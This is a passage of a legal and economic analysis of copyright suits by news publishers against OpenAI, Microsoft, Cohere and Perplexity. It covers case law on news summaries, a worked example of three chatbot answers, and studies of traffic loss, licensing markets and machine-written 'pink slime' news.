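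OpenAI also cites *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), although the Associated Press won that case. During the First World War, British and French authorities barred the International News Service from their cables. The service copied war news from the Associated Press's bulletin boards and early East Coast editions and wired it to its own client papers, some of which were in the West and could print it as early as the Associated Press's members did. The Supreme Court agreed that the news in an article "is not the creation of the writer" and that copyright did not protect it. But the Court upheld an order against the copying as unfair competition, for as long as the news kept its commercial value.

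That part of the ruling survives as a narrow "hot news" claim, which the Times and the Daily News group brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers had to show that the facts were time-sensitive, that the companies were free-riding on their work, and that this threatened the existence of their service. Judge Stein dismissed the claims in an April opinion (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). Under the Second Circuit's definition, a free rider sells someone else's news as if it had gathered the news itself. Most of the prompts in the body of the complaints asked for particular articles by title, and most of the answers repeated the title. In the other examples, the prompts quoted the articles, and the publishers had not alleged that ChatGPT delivered the text while it was still fresh enough to earn them money.

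A resident who asks which local wells are unsafe doesn't name an article, so part of that reasoning would not apply. But ChatGPT normally links to what it has fetched, and the Second Circuit held in 2011 that a website reporting investment banks' stock recommendations was not a free rider because it credited the banks.

Ziff Davis tried a different claim under state law, that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on the publisher's articles. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI*, dismissed it that December as in substance a copyright claim. Federal copyright law displaces most state claims about the copying of articles, even when the defendant took only facts, which copyright doesn't protect. A publisher that objects to a chatbot's answer therefore has little choice but to show that the answer took expression.

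### Twenty of the 22 abstracts in *Nihon v. Comline*

The Second Circuit's main decision on news summaries is *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), which OpenAI cites for the rule that anyone may summarise and reprint facts. The court stated that rule but found that 20 of the 22 summaries before it infringed.

Comline sold English "abstracts" of news articles, about 17,000 of them in 1997. Roughly a third came from publications of Nihon Keizai Shimbun, the Japanese business publisher known as Nikkei. According to the opinion, reproduced in Go Syfert's *Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Inc. v. Comline Bus. Data, Inc*, editors chose the articles, translators put them into English, and rewriters gave them a consistent style, all in about 36 minutes per article. Comline argued that it had copied only facts. Judge Denise Cote, who later decided *Meltwater*, ruled against it, and the appeals court then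 compared the abstracts with the articles for itself.

Most of the abstracts followed the articles sentence by sentence. Comline occasionally merged two sentences or split one, but it largely kept the order and grouping of the facts, and the average abstract used about two-thirds of the protectable material. The court relied on *Wainwright Securities v. Wall Street Transcript* (1977), which concerned summaries of financial research. Under *Wainwright*, copyright in a report covers the writer's choice of words, analysis, structure and emphasis on particular developments. The summaries in that case infringed even though they named their source.

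The court found that two abstracts did not infringe. One used nearly all the facts in its article but put them in a new order and in new sentences. The other kept the article's structure but covered only the first of six paragraphs, about 20 percent of the material. The court called the second "a close call" and declined to make 20 percent a safe limit, writing that one cannot "determine infringement through a simple word count".

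OpenAI's brief quotes the Second Circuit, by way of Stein's April opinion, on a work that "does not purloin protected expression". The court was describing the abstract that rearranged the facts, and the phrase also fits an answer that ChatGPT composes from several sources well. It doesn't fit the 20 abstracts that the court found infringing, and an answer that goes through a single article point by point could easily resemble those.

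Many of the articles were in Japanese, so an abstract could infringe without sharing a word with its source. OpenAI's search of ChatGPT conversations for word-for-word passages would have missed such an abstract.

Comline also pointed out that the 20 abstracts were a tiny part of its yearly output, and the 20 articles a tiny part of the 90,000 that Nikkei published each year. The court was not persuaded, because each article has its own copyright protection. By the same reasoning, a low rate of copying is not a defense to a claim about an article that ChatGPT did copy.

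The decision also has a passage that helps OpenAI a good deal. Judge Cote had held against Comline the fact that its abstracts took "the crucial facts and ideas" from the articles. The Second Circuit said this was the wrong focus, because crucial facts get no more protection than minor ones. A chatbot may therefore report the most valuable finding in an investigation if it uses its own words and its own order.

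### Judge Stein on summaries of news and of novels

Stein applied *Nihon* to ChatGPT and Copilot in his April 2025 opinion. The Center for Investigative Reporting had complained about "abridgments" of its articles, apparently meaning detailed summaries, often in bullet points. Stein compared the examples in one exhibit with the original articles and found no substantial similarity. The summaries differed in style, tone, length, sentence structure and arrangement of facts. He thought this clear enough to decide without a jury. He dismissed that part of the claim with prejudice, so the Center cannot bring it again.

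OpenAI now tells Stein that he has "already rejected" the news plaintiffs' claim that its models infringe by summarising facts, which makes the ruling sound broader than it was. He ruled only on the examples in the Center's exhibit, and the other plaintiffs have their own. When OpenAI challenged most of Ziff Davis's complaint later in 2025, it did not ask him to dismiss the claim about outputs. The sentence OpenAI quotes from the April opinion is also limited to works whose "only similarity" concerns facts and ideas. A publisher would deny that an answer that keeps its article's structure fits that description.

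Even so, the ruling helps OpenAI. Chatbots often produce bulleted lists of an article's main points, and Stein found that even detailed lists of this kind took nothing that copyright protects.

On October 27, 2025, Stein reached the opposite result for books. The authors suing OpenAI, who include George R.R. Martin and John Grisham, claimed that ChatGPT infringed by summarising their novels and outlining sequels. OpenAI replied that these were like the news summaries Stein had approved in April. As Hussain and Gordils recount, he disagreed after reading a detailed summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. He wrote that the summary conveyed the "overall tone and feel" of the novel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". He thought a jury could say the same of ChatGPT's outline for an alternative sequel.

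Stein did not go through all the outputs the authors had submitted. Most were much less detailed than those two, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion to dismiss claim* (2025), and he needed only some plausible examples to let the claim go forward. A two-sentence description of a novel might still be lawful.

The two rulings are consistent because a novel has much more left than a news article once the facts are taken out. Martin invented the events in his book, so even a summary in entirely new words is made of things he created. The reporter didn't invent the school board's vote, so if ChatGPT recounts it in its own words and its own order, the answer contains nothing the reporter created.

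Some journalism is harder to classify as fact or expression. A product review or a political column contains judgments as well as facts, and *Wainwright* gives some protection to a writer's analysis. The plot and characters of a magazine feature about a murder trial are real, so the elements that counted most for Martin would count for very little, even if the feature reads like a novel. The writer would have to rely on the order of scenes, the emphasis and the phrasing, which a short summary tends to lose.

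In the October ruling, Stein expressly left fair use open. Willett adds that Stein called it a fact-intensive question, of the kind courts usually leave until summary judgment, the stage the litigation has now reached.

### *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* and the Perplexity suits

Another judge in the same court has considered answers that a chatbot wrote from retrieved news. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, the Guardian and Vox Media, sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere asked the court to dismiss their claim over "substitutive summaries", meaning ones that could replace the articles. It did not challenge the claims about training or crawling websites for real-time answers, according to News/Media Alliance's *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*.

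Cohere said its summaries "differ in style, tone, length, and sentence structure" from the articles, almost the same words Stein had used about the Center's examples in his April opinion. McMahon (2025) rejected the argument in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, after looking at the 75 outputs that the publishers had attached. According to the publishers, 50 included verbatim copies and the other 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. When asked about "the unknowability of the undecided voter", Cohere's model, Command, allegedly replied with eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article, barely changed. McMahon held that a jury should decide whether such outputs infringe. She also rejected Cohere's argument that *Nihon* set a 20 percent rule, because the court in that case had disclaimed one.

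McMahon's decision doesn't contradict Stein's, because she was considering whole paragraphs and he was considering bullet points. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) finds Cohere's argument almost frivolous in light of the exhibit, and suggests that Cohere may have meant only outputs that did not regurgitate articles. If so, the decision offers little guidance on a summary that copies no sentences. The word "substitutive" doesn't help with that question either, because it describes a summary's effect on the market. That effect matters for fair use, but an answer can replace the article for a reader while taking only facts.

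The publishers' allegations also suggest that retrieval can cause copying that training alone would not. Command could repeat an article when retrieval put the text in its input. When users asked for a particular article with retrieval off, it often produced a fake one, which is why the publishers also sued over their trademarks. Users could also open full copies of the retrieved articles, including paywalled ones, in a panel called "Under the Hood". OpenAI says that Browse does not display the text it fetches, so the claim about the panel would not apply to ChatGPT.

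McMahon had to assume the allegations were true, and the publishers' own investigators had written the prompts. Chat GPT Is Eating the World argues that such evidence should count for much less at summary judgment, when a court should want examples from normal use. OpenAI can say the same about answers that its opponents' lawyers and experts elicited from ChatGPT. To answer that objection, the news plaintiffs need examples from real conversations, and they accuse OpenAI of deleting or withholding many of them.

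Perplexity, whose search engine answers questions from retrieved web pages, faces several similar suits in New York. Britannica (2025) alleges that Perplexity's answers are often near-verbatim copies, summaries or abridgements of the pages it retrieves. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, won a ruling in August 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) shows that the court decided only whether the case could be heard in New York. The court did not compare any answers with articles.

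After the Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity, the company told the court in February 2026 that any infringing output resulted from "highly atypical, litigation-driven" queries and not from its own conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). In April it added that the newspapers had failed to allege infringing outputs for "nearly every asserted copyright", according to MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026).

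The April argument uses the logic of *Nihon* against publishers. If every article has its own protection, a newspaper that proves Perplexity copied a hundred articles has proved nothing about the rest of its archive. The news plaintiffs face the same problem, because no court could compare answers with their 10.8 million works one pair at a time. They may be able to use datasets to prove that millions of articles were used in training, but they will probably be limited to proving far fewer infringing answers.

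### Three answers to one news item

Suppose the county newspaper that investigated the contaminated wells also printed its findings as a brief of 49 words:

> For eleven years the Harmons mixed baby formula with water the county called safe. It was poison. Tests by this newspaper found nitrate in their well at three times the federal limit. Of 40 wells along Route 9, 17 failed. The county had checked none of them since 2015.

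A resident asks a chatbot whether the wells on Route 9 are safe. The chatbot fetches the brief and could reply in any of these ways:

- Bare fact: "Many are not. The local newspaper tested 40 wells and 17 failed."
- Close paraphrase: "The Harmon family spent eleven years making infant formula with water that officials had declared safe. In fact it was toxic. The newspaper's testing measured nitrate in the family's well at triple the federal maximum. Seventeen of 40 wells on Route 9 did not pass. Officials had inspected none of them since 2015."
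- Near-copy: "For eleven years the Harmons mixed baby formula with water the county called safe. It was poison. Newspaper tests found nitrate in their well at three times the federal limit. Of 40 wells along Route 9, 17 failed. The county had checked none of them since 2015."

Repeating the bare fact does not infringe. The fact may have been expensive to establish, since somebody had to pay for 40 laboratory tests, but under *Feist* that expense does not earn it copyright protection, and under *Nihon* neither does its importance. The chatbot also uses some of the same words, such as "17" and "failed", but there are only so many ways to report a test result.

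The close paraphrase probably infringes, though a judge might well leave it to a jury. The answer changes nearly every phrase but keeps all the reporter's choices in the same order. It opens with a family and a baby's bottle, holds back the totals until the fourth sentence and finishes on the county's neglect. Comline's translators did much the same thing. OpenAI could reply, with some support, that five sentences of fact leave little arrangement to protect, because the Second Circuit requires more copying when a work is partly unprotected. If the chatbot had put the totals first and listed the other facts as bullet points, Stein's April ruling would strongly favour OpenAI.

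The result also depends on the length of the original. Suppose those 49 words were the opening of the newspaper's 1,500-word investigation. The paraphrase would then cover about 3 percent of the article. In *Nihon*, an abstract that closely followed 20 percent of an article narrowly avoided infringement. The same answer can therefore infringe a short news item but not a long feature.

The near-copy of the news brief is the easy case for the publisher because it changes only the words that identify the newspaper, much as Command allegedly changed little in the New Yorker's paragraphs. A link to the source would not excuse the copying, because the summaries in *Wainwright* also credited their sources. The publisher would have a harder case if the 49 words came from the long investigation, though exact copying can infringe in smaller amounts than paraphrase.

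The chatbot's owner could still claim fair use for the paraphrase or the near-copy. Comline made that claim for its abstracts and lost on three of the four factors. The fourth, the factual nature of news, was at most neutral. The near-copy would be even harder to defend than Comline's abstracts, because Comline had at least translated the articles.

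## How to measure harm to news publishers

The fourth fair use factor is how the copying affects the market for the articles or their value. The publishers say they lose in three ways. Readers who get an answer from a chatbot don't visit the newspaper's website. AI companies that copy articles for free don't buy licences. And machine-written news, which costs almost nothing to produce, competes with theirs for readers and advertising. Researchers have measured the first loss fairly well, at least for Google's AI summaries. The other two depend more on what the law counts as harm.

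### Who has to prove what

According to PPC Land, the publishers argue that whether traffic fell is legally irrelevant because OpenAI and Microsoft must prove fair use. OpenAI replies that only a "meaningful or significant" effect counts, the standard in *Authors Guild v. Google*, and that the publishers have not measured any such effect.

The Second Circuit dealt with a similar gap in the evidence in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, scanned printed books and lent the copies online for free. Its experts found no effect on the publishers' sales, and the publishers had no data of their own. The court found market harm anyway, because a free copy of a whole book is an obvious substitute for a paid one. So publishers can win this factor without a traffic study. But a chatbot's answer is rarely a full copy of an article, so Judge Stein can't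 infer harm from it as easily.

The factor also covers what would happen if this kind of copying became widespread, so evidence that ChatGPT took few readers in its early years would not settle the matter. OpenAI answers that even widespread use of facts from the public internet causes no harm that copyright law recognises.

### Visits to the plaintiffs' websites

OpenAI's main evidence is a study by Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired. Goldfarb used data on individual users to test whether people visited the plaintiffs' websites less after they started using ChatGPT, and he found no effect. He had too little data to do this for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he examined their overall web traffic and again found no effect.

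Tracking individuals is a better method than measuring a website's total traffic, which can fall because Google changed its rankings or because an election ended. The publishers' experts criticise the study, but OpenAI does not describe their objections in its account.

Any study of this kind has a weakness, though, because people choose when to start using ChatGPT. Someone who takes it up at the start of a job search or a new project may read more of everything for a while, which would hide a loss of readers. The length of the study matters too. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked the desktop browsing of US households between October 2024 and July 2025. Households that began using ChatGPT regularly searched Google, Bing and Yahoo more often than comparable households for about a month. Their searches then fell, and by weeks 20 to 30 were down by about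 39 percent of the earlier average. A study that ended after four weeks would have missed this fall and reported an increase. These figures cover searches, not visits to newspapers, but Goldfarb's result also depends on how long he followed each user. It depends as well on how small an effect his data could have detected, since a study can miss a 2 percent loss that would still cost the Times a lot of money.

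Shi and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem of choice. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The researchers compared households that already used ChatGPT without an account with households that used Google's Gemini. The ChatGPT households used it more after that date, but their conventional searching did not detectably change overall. Only those that had searched little to begin with cut back, by 3.7 searches a week, or 36 percent. This independent evidence fits Goldfarb's result better than the publishers' account.

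The researchers' evidence on links favours the publishers. ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website 5.4 percent of the time, compared with 31.1 percent for Google queries. Sessions and queries are not equivalent, because a session may be a request that doesn't require a website, such as fixing computer code. But the gap barely changed when the researchers compared sessions that took place amid similar browsing. Websites that rely on advertising did especially badly, with a share of ChatGPT's referrals 27.5 percentage points below their share of Google's.

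Both results come from a period when few people used ChatGPT for search. In the whole panel, Google sent about 31.5 million visits to other websites, 187 times as many as ChatGPT's 168,000. By November 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, according to a report that Shi and colleagues cite, so an effect that was too small to detect in early 2025 might be easy to detect now.

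OpenAI also points to the plaintiffs' finances. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and is on course for 15 million by the end of 2027. Ziff Davis's revenue grew by 3.5 percent in 2025, and its annual report for that year did not list generative AI as a material risk. PPC Land adds that the Times's digital advertising revenue was $114.0 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 20.7 percent. But it also reports that a day after the Times published that figure, Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health websites by $54.8 million as their advertising revenue fell.

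Company results are weak evidence for either side. A publisher can grow while losing readers to ChatGPT, if it would have grown faster otherwise, and it can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. The Times also sells games and recipes, so its subscriber count doesn't measure demand for its news articles.

### Copilot's click rates and Cloudflare's ratios

The publishers have one comparison from Microsoft's own files. Users clicked through to the websites of the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis at a lower rate from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search. PPC Land reports that the public version of the publishers' brief redacts the size of the difference.

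Microsoft will find these records harder to dismiss than an outside estimate, since they concern its own products and the plaintiffs' own sites. But they don't measure lost visits. Suppose that users clicked on 5 percent of the links to the Times that Bing displayed, and on 2 percent of those in Copilot. For every million links displayed in Copilot, the Times would lose 30,000 visits, but only if all those users would otherwise have typed the same question into Bing. Some would not have searched at all. Others may ask Copilot questions that a single sentence can answer, which lead to few clicks on any search engine.

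The only traffic figure the brief gives in full comes from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many publishers and sells them tools for controlling crawlers. He compared the number of pages a company copies from websites with the number of visitors it sends back. In 2015 Google copied two pages for each visitor. By June 2025 the ratio was 18 to 1 for Google and 1,500 to 1 for OpenAI. Cloudflare's published figure for OpenAI in mid-2025 was lower, at 1,091 to 1, and a dashboard it opened in July 2026 showed ratios ranging from 118 to 1 to nearly 50,000 to 1.

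Publishers let Google copy their pages because Google sent them readers, and these ratios show that OpenAI sends far fewer for each page it copies. But a crawl ratio does not measure how many readers publishers lose. Suppose OpenAI copies 1.5 million pages in a month and sends publishers 1,000 visitors, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. If it copies another 1.5 million pages to train a new model, the ratio doubles to 3,000 to 1, even though publishers have lost no readers. If it instead answers ten times as many questions from the pages it already has, publishers might lose many more readers while the ratio stays the same.

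The ratio also combines copying for training with copying to answer questions. It misses visitors whose browser or app doesn't report where they came from. Above all, it can't show what a publisher lost, because it has no baseline for how many people would have visited if the chatbot had not answered them.

### Experiments with Google's AI Overviews

An experiment can supply that baseline, and the best one so far concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places on its results pages. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group used Google as usual. For the second group, the extension removed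 every AI Overview before the user saw it and moved the other results up. For the third group, the extension sent users to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

AI Overviews came up in about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on an ordinary result 0.38 times on average, while people whose extension hid it clicked 0.61 times. The summaries therefore cut clicks by about 38 percent in the April draft. PPC Land reports that in the June revision, clicks fell by 39.8 percent and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5 percent. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches people made did not change, so neither made up for the lost clicks.

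On searches that did not trigger a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. The loss across all searches was about ten clicks per hundred searches (42 percent of 0.23). It was greatest for the top three results and when the summary was at the top of the page.

Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that visitors stayed on publishers' pages for about as long, and left immediately about as often, whether or not they had seen a summary. They say these data seem to contradict Google's response to complaints about traffic, which is that the remaining clicks are worth more.

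People whose summaries the extension removed were also just as satisfied with their searches at the end of the experiment. This is relevant to another part of the fourth factor, under which the court may weigh the public benefit of a use against the owner's loss. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's benefits are vast. If users of a similar service were just as satisfied without its answers, the benefit of those answers may be smaller than their popularity suggests. But these users still had Google's links, and the experiment didn't test the many things that ChatGPT does besides answering search questions.

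Less rigorous studies point the same way:

- *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data from 2025. People clicked on a result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The two kinds of page answer different kinds of question, so the study doesn't claim that the summaries caused the gap.
- Digital Content Next, a trade group for publishers, surveyed its members about eight weeks in mid-2025. The median publisher had 10 percent fewer visits from Google search than a year before, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), and twice as many reported falls as gains.
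- UCLA Anderson Review reports an estimate that up to 68 percent of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website. It adds that Business Insider's traffic from unpaid search results fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025. That period began seven months before ChatGPT appeared and two years before Google introduced AI Overviews widely, so AI can't explain all of the fall.

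*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that publishers may benefit from letting AI companies crawl their sites. It compared publishers that blocked AI crawlers with publishers that had not yet done so. The first group's traffic fell by about 7 percent within six weeks, in all three sources of traffic data. One explanation is that people who see a newspaper named in a chatbot's answer later go directly to its website. OpenAI could cite this as a sign that its products help the press. But the study measures the effect of a publisher blocking crawlers while chatbots still answer from other publishers' articles. A newspaper may lose traffic by blocking crawlers on its own and still be worse off than if no chatbot answered from the news.

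Google is not a party to this case, and its results do not apply directly to OpenAI and Microsoft. An AI Overview appears after the user has already made a search, so any click it prevents might have gone to a website. Copilot's answers in Bing are similar enough that Agarwal and Sen's estimate is a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect, though not to its size. ChatGPT only takes a reader from a publisher if the user would otherwise have looked for an article. In those cases, the loss per question could well be larger than with AI Overviews, since ChatGPT shows a few links with its answer, while Google shows a full page of them below. The AI Mode group, who saw something closer to ChatGPT, clicked through to publishers even less than those who saw AI Overviews, but Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because so many people in that group dropped out or evaded the extension.

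### Which lost readers count

Suppose a resident learns from ChatGPT that 17 of the 40 wells on Route 9 failed the newspaper's tests, and so doesn't open the article. The click studies would all record a lost visit. Under *Authors Guild v. Google*, that loss doesn't count as market harm, because the newspaper doesn't own the fact the resident wanted. The loss would count if ChatGPT had given the resident a near-copy of the article, but the click studies would record it the same way.

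OpenAI relies heavily on the distinction, arguing that the publishers' experts describe ChatGPT as a substitute for news because it satisfies "user demand for information", which is the argument the Second Circuit rejected. The publishers could reply that the court had in mind an occasional sale lost to a search tool that sent many other readers to the books, whereas a chatbot can take a large share of a newspaper's visitors. The court's reference to "some" loss gives this reply some support. But the court's reason was that copyright doesn't protect facts, and that reason applies however many readers a publisher loses. In the part of the litigation about books, OpenAI (2026) makes the same point about competition from new works, arguing that if copyright disregards a kind of loss, it does so whatever the size of the loss.

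An experiment could separate the loss of readers to the facts from the loss to copied expression. Researchers would show some users answers that state only the facts of an article, show others answers that keep its wording and structure, and compare how many in each group went on to read the article. If both groups had equally low click rates, the publishers would be losing readers to the facts. If the second group clicked much less, the difference would be a fair estimate of the harm from copied expression. None of the click studies did this. Without such evidence, the burden of proof, which falls on OpenAI and Microsoft, may decide the question.

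The lost-reader argument is weaker still for training. Most of the Times's articles in the case are decades old, and OpenAI says people who learn old facts from ChatGPT have no less reason to read today's paper. The click studies concern answers drawn from current web pages, so the publishers can use them against Copilot and Browse but hardly against pretraining.

### The licences that publishers have sold

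The second kind of loss, which doesn't depend on readers, is the fee a publisher could have earned by licensing the articles that OpenAI copied without a licence. The Copyright Alliance lists deals to show that a market for these licences exists. OpenAI agreed to license stories from the Associated Press in July 2023 and made an agreement that December with Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider. The Times licensed its work to Amazon in May 2025.

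The market was still growing in late 2026. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* (2026) reports that Apple has offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations, including local ones, to bring their journalism to users of its Siri assistant. Apple and the publishers did not disclose the terms.

The known prices are large for a newspaper but small compared with the cost of reporting. PPC Land reports that the Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or about $4,000 each. If Amazon pays the Times $20 million a year, the low end of press reports, that comes to $40 a work, or 1 percent of the cost.

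The purpose of each licence matters, because a company may pay to train on an archive, to answer questions from this morning's edition, or just for a reliable feed. The Apple partnerships concern what Siri can offer its users, so they are better evidence of a market for retrieval than of one for training. The same difficulty came up in the books half of the litigation. In January 2026 the authors asked, according to Law360, for details of OpenAI's $1 billion agreement with Disney because it might show that a market for training licences was feasible, but that agreement doesn't involve text.

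### *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* and the charge of circularity

The publishers' main authority on lost fees is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1994. Scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied articles from scientific journals for their files. The journals' publishers could not show that they had lost many subscriptions. But Texaco could have paid for the copies through the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells companies permission to photocopy, and the court counted the fees Texaco had avoided as harm. It reasoned that an unpaid use is less fair when there is a convenient way to pay. The court limited this harm to lost fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

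The obvious objection to counting lost fees as harm is that a lost fee is a legal loss only if the publisher had a right to charge it, which is what the publishers have to prove. Everyone who makes fair use of a work saves a fee. If a newspaper announced that critics must pay $50 to quote two of its sentences, each critic who quoted them without paying would cost it $50, but the criticism would be no less fair a use than before.

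The Second Circuit addressed the problem in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). A publisher had printed small reproductions of concert posters in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead after failing to agree on a fee with the company that owned them. The court held that the use was transformative and that the owner could not claim fees from a "transformative market", even if it had begun to sell licences there. The publisher's earlier willingness to pay didn't count against it either, which helps OpenAI explain why it has paid some news organisations and not others.

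So the court has to decide the purpose of the copying before it can decide whether lost licence fees count as harm. If training is highly transformative, *Bill Graham* applies and the lost fees don't count. The California judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both took this view. If retrieving an article to answer a question serves much the same purpose as the article, *Texaco* applies, and the licensing deals with Amazon and Apple are strong evidence of harm.

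*Fox News v. TVEyes* makes retrieval harder for OpenAI to defend. The Second Circuit found TVEyes's service modestly transformative but still counted Fox's lost licence fees as harm, because TVEyes's clients had shown that people would pay for such a service. OpenAI could therefore win narrowly on the purpose of Browse and still lose because of the publishers' lost licence fees.

### Sag's argument and the reply

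In his brief, Sag rejects the claim of lost fees for training. He cites the rule that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. He also argues that licences that give a company access or settle the threat of a lawsuit don't establish a broader market for permission to train, and that licensing content "at internet scale is impossible".

The point about access and lawsuits is persuasive for some of the deals. Part of each price may reflect the risk of losing in court, and a ruling for OpenAI would remove that part.

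OpenAI also argues that, because its models train on hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), negotiating over any single work would cost far more than the work adds. It cites *White v. West Publishing* (2014), in which a New York judge found no market for licences to lawyers' briefs because arranging them would cost too much.

That is true of one article but less so of an archive. OpenAI could have licensed the archives of all five news plaintiffs in five negotiations. If the 6.3 million articles that the plaintiffs' experts trace to training average 600 words, they total about 5 billion tokens. That would be 1 percent of a 500-billion-token collection, but only 0.05 percent of a 10-trillion-token one. Several AI companies have also paid for news, whereas nobody had offered to license the lawyer's briefs in *White*.

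The music industry has made the fullest reply, in a case that music publishers brought against Anthropic in California. *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), from the RIAA, the trade body for American record companies, argues that a working market for training licences already exists, which removes "the danger of circularity". A brief by the law firm Pryor Cashman in the same case says music companies have long licensed huge catalogues to technology firms, including some that now invest heavily in generative AI.

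This answers the claim that large-scale licensing can't work, at least for industries in which a few companies own most of the rights. It is less convincing for the web as a whole, where millions of people own a page or two each, because a rule that OpenAI must pay the Times would apply to them as well. An existing market also doesn't remove the circularity altogether. It shows that the fees are real, but under *Bill Graham* even real fees don't count if the use is transformative.

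Retrieval avoids most of these difficulties. ChatGPT fetches specific pages, so OpenAI knows whose work it has used for each answer and could pay the publisher for each use. OpenAI doesn't need an agreement with every site owner first, because Browse can skip a page whose owner refuses. Sag's objection about scale concerns training, where a developer needs an enormous amount of text at once.

Sag also gives the publishers an argument about training, since he accepts that "lawful access" may be relevant to the fourth factor. A developer that gets round a newspaper's paywall avoids paying the subscription price. Counting that price as harm isn't circular, because the newspaper charges it to every reader, whatever the reader does with the article. The sum may be tiny, however. OpenAI argues in the half of the litigation about books that one lost sale doesn't significantly affect the market,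 and one avoided subscription to the Chicago Tribune wouldn't either.

### Competition from machine-written news

The last kind of loss requires no copying in the output. The news publishers apply Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution to "pink slime", their term for low-quality articles on websites that pose as real news outlets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For 'Pink Slime'* (2025), they asked the court in September 2025 to make OpenAI disclose how such sites use its models, and said that the sites divert traffic and revenue from reputable publishers.

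In its brief, the News/Media Alliance calculates from OpenAI's published rates that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800, or two-thirds of a cent each, according to PPC Land. A million such articles contain 500 million words, or about 667 million tokens at the usual estimate of four tokens to three words, so the publishers were assuming a price of about $10 per million tokens.

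The owner of a pink slime site could generate almost 590,000 articles for the $4,000 that the Times spends on an average work. But the Times's money pays for someone to attend a trial or test a product, while the site owner's money would pay only for text, not for finding out anything new, checking it, running a website or attracting readers.

The low price does explain why such sites can survive. If an advertiser pays $2 for a thousand views, an article that cost two-thirds of a cent recovers its cost after four views. PPC Land reports that some machine-written sites publish up to 1,200 articles a day, and the text for those would cost about $8. The publishers cite Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

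The same arithmetic shows why the number of articles is a poor measure of harm. When four views are enough, a site can publish hundreds of thousands of articles that almost nobody reads. To show dilution, the publishers need to know how many readers, or how much advertising, moved from their websites to these sites. PPC Land's account of their brief gives the cost of the articles and the number of sites, but no figure for how much of the publishers' audience the sites took.

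The usual tests would not detect dilution either. In the part of the litigation brought by book authors, OpenAI's economist Gregory Leonard compared sales of more than 100 of the authors' books with sales of books OpenAI had not trained on, and found no significant difference. His method is a sensible way to look for harm to particular books, but machine-written novels would compete with every human novel, whether or not a model had trained on it. If dilution had cut sales of both groups by a tenth, his comparison would still have shown no difference. A study of dilution would have to compare whole markets, such as towns or subjects that pink slime sites cover heavily and ones they have ignored.

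Judges and officials disagree about whether dilution counts even if proven. The Copyright Office thinks it does. According to Lowenstein Sandler's summary, the Justice Department thinks competition from AI matters only when an output is substantially similar to protected expression or substitutes for it. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup compared the theory to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. Sag points out that Judge Chhabria's remarks on dilution did not decide *Kadrey* and that the parties had not briefed the issue. OpenAI argues that Second Circuit law rules out the theory because a new article that takes no protected expression is lawful competition, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

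The comparison to schoolchildren is weak, since no class of pupils can write a million articles for $6,800. Sag's brief has a better objection: individual rights are "a poor fit" for a collective harm. Each publisher has to show that copying its own articles caused its loss, but ChatGPT would write pink slime just as fluently without the Denver Post's articles in its training data. The publishers could answer that the fourth factor covers widespread copying, so the court should imagine the model without anyone's unlicensed news. The expert admission they rely on elsewhere, that the models did not need news to generalise, weakens this answer. If a model trained without newspapers could write passable news articles, the flood of generated articles would have come anyway, and the copying did not cause it.

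The publishers have a stronger claim when a site feeds the day's articles into a model to be rewritten, which is part of what they mean by "pink slime". The harm then comes from identifiable articles, and a court can compare each one with its copy. But the site's owner chose what to copy, so the publishers would have to show that OpenAI is responsible for what its customer did.

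## Whether publishers consented by leaving their sites open to crawlers

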